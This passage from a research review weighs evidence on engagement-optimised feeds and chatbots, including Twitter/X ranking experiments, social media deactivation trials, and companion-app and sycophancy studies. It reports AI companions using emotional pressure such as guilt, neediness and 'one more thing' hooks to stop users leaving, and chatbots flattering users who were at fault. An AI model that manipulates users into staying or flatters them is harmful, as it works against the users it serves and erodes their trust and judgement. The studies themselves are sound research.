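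## Evidence from real users

A single run of a simulation can reveal what an agent does, how much engagement it gets and how its users fare. Studies of real people usually cover only part of this, so it helps to ask three questions separately:

- Does the system behave this way?
- Does the behaviour increase engagement?
- Does it leave users worse off?

People may leave a chatbot conversation even if the chatbot pleads with them to stay. They may also spend longer on a feed because it has improved.

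In a randomised experiment, chance decides who gets which feed or chatbot, so later differences between the groups are probably effects of the system. In a survey, people have chosen how much to use a product, so heavy users may have differed from light users before they started using it.

### Twitter's ranking and what its users wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) reports a February 2023 audit of the personalised feeds of 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the top ten tweets from each person's feed before the person could see them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, in random order.

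Twitter's ranking at the time relied on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet. The table shows the differences between the ranked tweets and the most recent ones in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary. Researchers often call 0.2 SD a small effect and 0.5 SD a medium one.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
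| Author expresses anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Author is hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies | | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of their political opponents | | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | **+0.06** | **−0.18** |

Twitter's ranking clearly selected angrier tweets. It also increased engagement, according to Twitter's own randomised tests, which Milli and colleagues cite. Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets it selected, and the evidence that they didn't want them is limited to political tweets.

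The researchers expected the ranked feed to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their algorithms for retention and a pleasant feed should bring people back. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt more anger, sadness and anxiety, the other three emotions in the survey.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked about 20 tweets for each person by whether that person wanted to see more like them. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Stated preferences are an awkward standard of welfare here, because some people may sincerely want a feed that insults only the other side.

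The audit measured reactions to single tweets, so it can't show whether the ranking changed anyone over time. The algorithm also influenced the audit's baseline, because people often follow accounts it has shown them.

### Experiments that change the feed

That last problem mattered in an experiment on the same platform, by then renamed X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study.

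Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 SD. It also moved their views on policy and current events by 0.12 SD in a conservative direction and made them more likely to follow conservative accounts. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on opinions, and Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because people keep following the accounts they found through it.

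During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Engagement fell, but the researchers detected no change in polarisation or political attitudes. If X is a guide, the ranked feeds may have had an earlier effect that removing them did not undo. The comparison is inexact because only about a quarter of the participants on X had been using the chronological feed, and people who choose that feed may respond differently from everyone else.

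The X experiment is the closest counterpart, with real users, to the simulations of user tampering, and it supports one of their premises, that a feed can alter the user state. It doesn't show that the new opinions caused the extra engagement, or that the algorithm promoted conservative content for that reason. The algorithm also didn't significantly change hostility between supporters of the two parties, so the experiment provides no evidence for the kind of polarisation that Kasirzadeh and Evans built into their simulated feed.

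Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being in either direction. But for the people who switched the algorithm on, the margins of error on the main outcomes were around 0.1 standard deviations, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested feeds designed to do good. Their browser extension altered people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. They assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' ordinary ranking or to one of five alternatives, which promoted, for example, constructive posts, reliable news, or posts likely to interest both Democrats and Republicans.

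Across the five alternatives, hostility between the parties fell by about 0.03 SD. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by 19 on X. The increase on X suggests that some commercial feeds don't get as much engagement as they could, so a platform may be able to improve its feed without losing any use.

Stray and colleagues detected no effect on well-being, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038 SD). The feeds that added news or challenged political stereotypes accounted for most of that decline. Designers could therefore disagree about whether these feeds are cooperative, depending on whether they care about social harmony or how people feel while scrolling. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people scroll on their phones, so a change to the whole platform might have larger effects.

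### Experiments that reduce use

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on giving up social media. It involved 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who used their platform for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers paid 27% of them to stay off it for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. They paid the rest to stay off for only the first week, so that everyone would feel part of a study about quitting.

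Allcott and colleagues found that people who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 SD better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. This is just over a fifth of the average effect of a psychological intervention, which they put at 0.27 SD. Leaving Instagram improved scores by 0.041 SD, but this was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for the number of outcomes tested.

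These effects are small, but app records showed that people who used Facebook less spent most of the time they saved in other smartphone apps. People who used Instagram less spent all of it in other apps. If those apps also maximise engagement, the experiment provides little evidence about the harm such apps do as a group.

Uncontrolled studies can show larger effects. In *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health*, young adults who cut down on social media for one week had 14.5% fewer symptoms of insomnia, an effect of 0.44 SD. Depression and anxiety also fell, while loneliness didn't change significantly. People starting a "detox" may expect to feel better, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of that expectation from the effect of using less. Allcott and colleagues also analysed their own data with standard non-experimental methods. The results differed from the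 experimental ones in unpredictable directions, so researchers can't correct a survey by assuming that it always exaggerates the harm.

The most important limitation of randomising individuals, according to Felton (2026) in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, is that a teenager who quits for an experiment still has friends who are online. If social media does harm by changing how a whole school spends its time, one person quitting won't reverse it, and may even leave that person more isolated.

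Sunstein (2026), in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, concludes from three studies that many people use social media because other people do, and know they would be better off if everyone used it less. Such people return to a platform every day while preferring that nobody did, which is one more reason to doubt return visits as a measure of welfare.

### What companion apps do when a user says goodbye

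Chatbots offer a clearer test of a single behaviour, because people often say they are about to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps respond. They sent each of six apps 200 goodbyes, each after a short conversation, and GPT-4o wrote the messages in place of a human user. Two of the researchers then judged whether each reply used emotional pressure to keep the user there.

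"Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions" examined how six companion apps replied when users said goodbye. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation to keep the user from leaving. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, produced no manipulative replies.

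Most conversations don't include a goodbye. In three sets of conversations with real people, De Freitas and colleagues found goodbyes in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, with higher rates in longer ones. If the average rate of pressure applied to those goodbyes, about 4% to 9% of all conversations would contain a manipulative farewell.

To test whether the replies work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. They randomly assigned the reply each person got. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes, and didn't know that staying would earn them extra pay. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

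| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | **98** | **3.6** | **43** |
| "Grabs" the user by the arm | 13% | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
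| Says it needs the user | 21% | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

(The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies fitted more than one description.)

Every kind of pressure prolonged the conversation. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, is for the number of messages, which started from a very low base. In absolute terms, the most effective reply added about 80 seconds and three or four messages.

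That reply was "before you go, I want to say one more thing". Participants who received it were more curious than those who got a neutral farewell, but curiosity statistically explained only a small part of their extra engagement, about 6 or 7 seconds in a follow-up experiment. Some of the rest may arise simply because users have to answer to find out what the one more thing is. Other replies made people angry, and anger predicted more messages but not more time. These users typically wrote a quick rebuke and left. Among people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 75% repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely, apparently treating the chatbot as they would a person.

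Enjoyment explained none of the increase. In the follow-up experiment with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but left enjoyment at about 57, which is good evidence that people didn't stay because they were having more fun. The evidence that curiosity and anger made them stay is somewhat weaker, because the researchers randomised the replies rather than the feelings, and asked about the feelings only after the conversation ended.

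For companion apps, the first two questions have fairly firm answers. But the experiments didn't measure whether 80 more seconds of conversation leaves anyone worse off, or how such replies affect a user who gets them every night.

### Advice from a flattering chatbot

Researchers have come closest to answering all three questions for sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but in 51% of cases, on average, the models told them they were not at fault.

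The researchers then ran two randomised experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in such a dispute and read either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. On a seven-point scale, the sycophantic version had these effects:

| | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
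| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. They would thus have rewarded the version that made them less willing to apologise. Similarly, users in A/B tests seemed to like the GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew.

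The effects also held regardless of personality, age or attitudes to AI. In the simulated training described earlier, Williams and colleagues worried that a chatbot would single out a vulnerable 2% of users. A much larger share of people may give the approval that encourages ordinary flattery.

One possible cause is that the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person less often and was less likely to consider their point of view. Cheng and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, so it needs a separate test.

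Whether users are worse off depends on how their welfare is judged. Repairing a relationship is usually a reasonable goal, but some participants may have been right about their own conflict, and nobody heard the other side. The study also compared two chatbots with each other, so some of the difference may have come from the critical one making people more conciliatory than they would have been without advice. Participants reported their intentions minutes after the conversation, and the study did not measure whether they later apologised or used the chatbot again.

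### Companion use over a year

Longer studies of chatbots mostly follow people who chose to use them. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. At follow-up, people who had used the chatbots intensively at the start still tended to do so, and were more likely to use them for companionship and to confide in them.

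Use at the start predicted well-being a year later only indirectly. Heavy early users tended to be heavy users later, and heavy later users reported slightly lower well-being. Starting 1 SD above the average intensity of use corresponded to well-being about 0.03 SD lower through this link. Heavy users also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for most of the association. Tamai and Dan's simulated students were affected in a similar way when a chatbot replaced conversations with friends.

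The same follow-up survey measured later use, time with other people and well-being, so it can't establish which came first. Moving to a new city, for example, may lead someone to see fewer people, feel worse and open the app more often. The study adjusts for how people felt at the start but can't adjust for everything that happened to them during the year. It also lost 63% of its participants, who may have fared differently from those who stayed.

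*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, found that those with fewer close contacts were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using the service. People who gave that reason had lower well-being. But heavier use in general was associated with higher well-being, which doesn't fit the simple view that engagement harms people.

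Self-selection can make a helpful app look harmful in a survey. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 20 are lonely and rate their lives at 4 out of 10, while the others rate theirs at 7. If 30% of the lonely people and 10% of the others use a companion app, users will average 5.7 and non-users 6.5, even if the app has no effect. If the app made every user half a point happier, users would average 6.2, which is still lower than the non-users' average.

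Experiments can avoid this problem, and De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier work as evidence that AI companions can relieve loneliness. A chatbot may relieve loneliness in the short term and still displace human contact in the long term, for example by improving a bad evening but making the user less likely to phone a friend the next day.

### Inferring a chatbot's policy from its transcripts

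Outsiders can study a commercial chatbot's replies, though they usually can't inspect its training. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated the response policies of GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika from about 47,000 turns of conversation. They sorted users' messages into five states, such as distress or a request for help, and the chatbots' replies into seven actions, such as giving advice, asking a question or pushing back.

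They then used *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. The version they chose assumes that an agent takes action a in state s with probability

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}}$$

where Q is the value of the action, including what it leads to. The method searches for rewards that make the recorded replies likely.

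When users described inner distress, GPT-4.1 gave advice more often than Character.AI, by 25 percentage points, and Replika, by 30. Replika tended to ask questions and express warmth, while Character.AI had no dominant response. Over four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions. It also seemed to ask fewer questions of people with more symptoms of depression, anxiety and loneliness, though the researchers treat comparisons between groups of users as exploratory.

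The companies' systems weren't compared under equal conditions. Users of Replika and Character.AI chose which conversations to donate, and only 47 Replika conversations met the criteria for analysis. The GPT-4.1 conversations came from an experiment in *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li et al., 2025), in which 110 people who already used AI companions talked once a week to a generic chatbot. By the third week, they had begun to see it much as they saw their own companions. Much of the relationship can evidently come from the user, even when the chatbot wasn't designed as a companion.

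Chu and colleagues state that their method can't recover a platform's training objective. Replika's questions, for example, might come from training that rewarded longer conversations, from example dialogues written by counsellors, or from a written instruction to show interest. All three could produce the same transcripts, and therefore the same inferred reward. A policy that changes over time isn't necessarily learning from reward either. The generic chatbot remembered earlier sessions, so its replies could change as its record of the user grew, without further training.

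### Connecting the behaviour to the training

Nearly all the evidence on chatbots has the same gap. Behaviour that resembles a learned engagement strategy doesn't show that reinforcement learning on engagement produced it. De Freitas and colleagues say they don't know whether the manipulative goodbyes came from optimisation, developers' instructions or some side effect of training.

Their own data give two reasons for doubt. Of the five apps that used emotional pressure, Chai used it least often, yet Chai is the company that has published its method of selecting replies to keep people talking. The mix of tactics is also odd for an engagement maximiser. Hinting at something more to come held people longest and didn't make them more likely to quit, so an agent rewarded for either session length or retention should favour it, but it made up only 16% of the manipulative replies. Claims of neediness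 were more common, although they were among the least effective at prolonging conversations and made people want to leave the app. Neither point is conclusive, because Chai may have changed its system since 2023, and long-term users may respond to neediness differently from strangers in an experiment.

A character might beg its partner to stay because the training data contains romantic fiction, or because users favour such characters. On three of the apps, the researchers chose from popular characters shown on the screen. If users write thousands of characters and the clingy ones attract the most conversation, the popular list will be full of them, even if the underlying model was never rewarded for engagement.

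Companies could test these explanations with material they already have. A developer that keeps copies of its model from each stage of training could send the same goodbyes to every copy. If the behaviour rose sharply after the stage that rewarded engagement, but not after the others, that would suggest that stage caused it. Retraining from the same starting point without the engagement reward would be a stronger test. If the behaviour disappeared, the reward was probably responsible. To interpret either result, outsiders would need to know what the reward contained, how much weight each part had, and which versions the company rejected after A/B tests.

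Recommender companies could similarly compare a short-horizon agent with a long-horizon one by running both on real feeds and surveying users about their opinions and well-being. This would test whether planning leads an agent to change people, and whether they are worse off as a result.

A full trial of chatbots would give three copies of one model the same amount of training, each with a different target: engagement, retention, or users' own later reports of how they were doing. A fourth copy would get no further training. Researchers would randomly assign consenting adults to use one of the four, with rules for stopping the trial if people came to harm. They would measure how the chatbots behaved, how much people used them and how users fared, and would have to follow up the people who quit.

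Such a trial would need about 4,400 people per version at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Allcott and colleagues found for Facebook. If people dropped out at the same rate as in the Character.AI study, it would have to start with nearly 12,000 per version. Detecting the social effects that concern Felton would require assigning whole communities, instead of individuals, to each version. Most universities couldn't run a trial this large, but large platforms already assign far more people to different versions of their products, as Pinterest did when it tested its revisit predictions.
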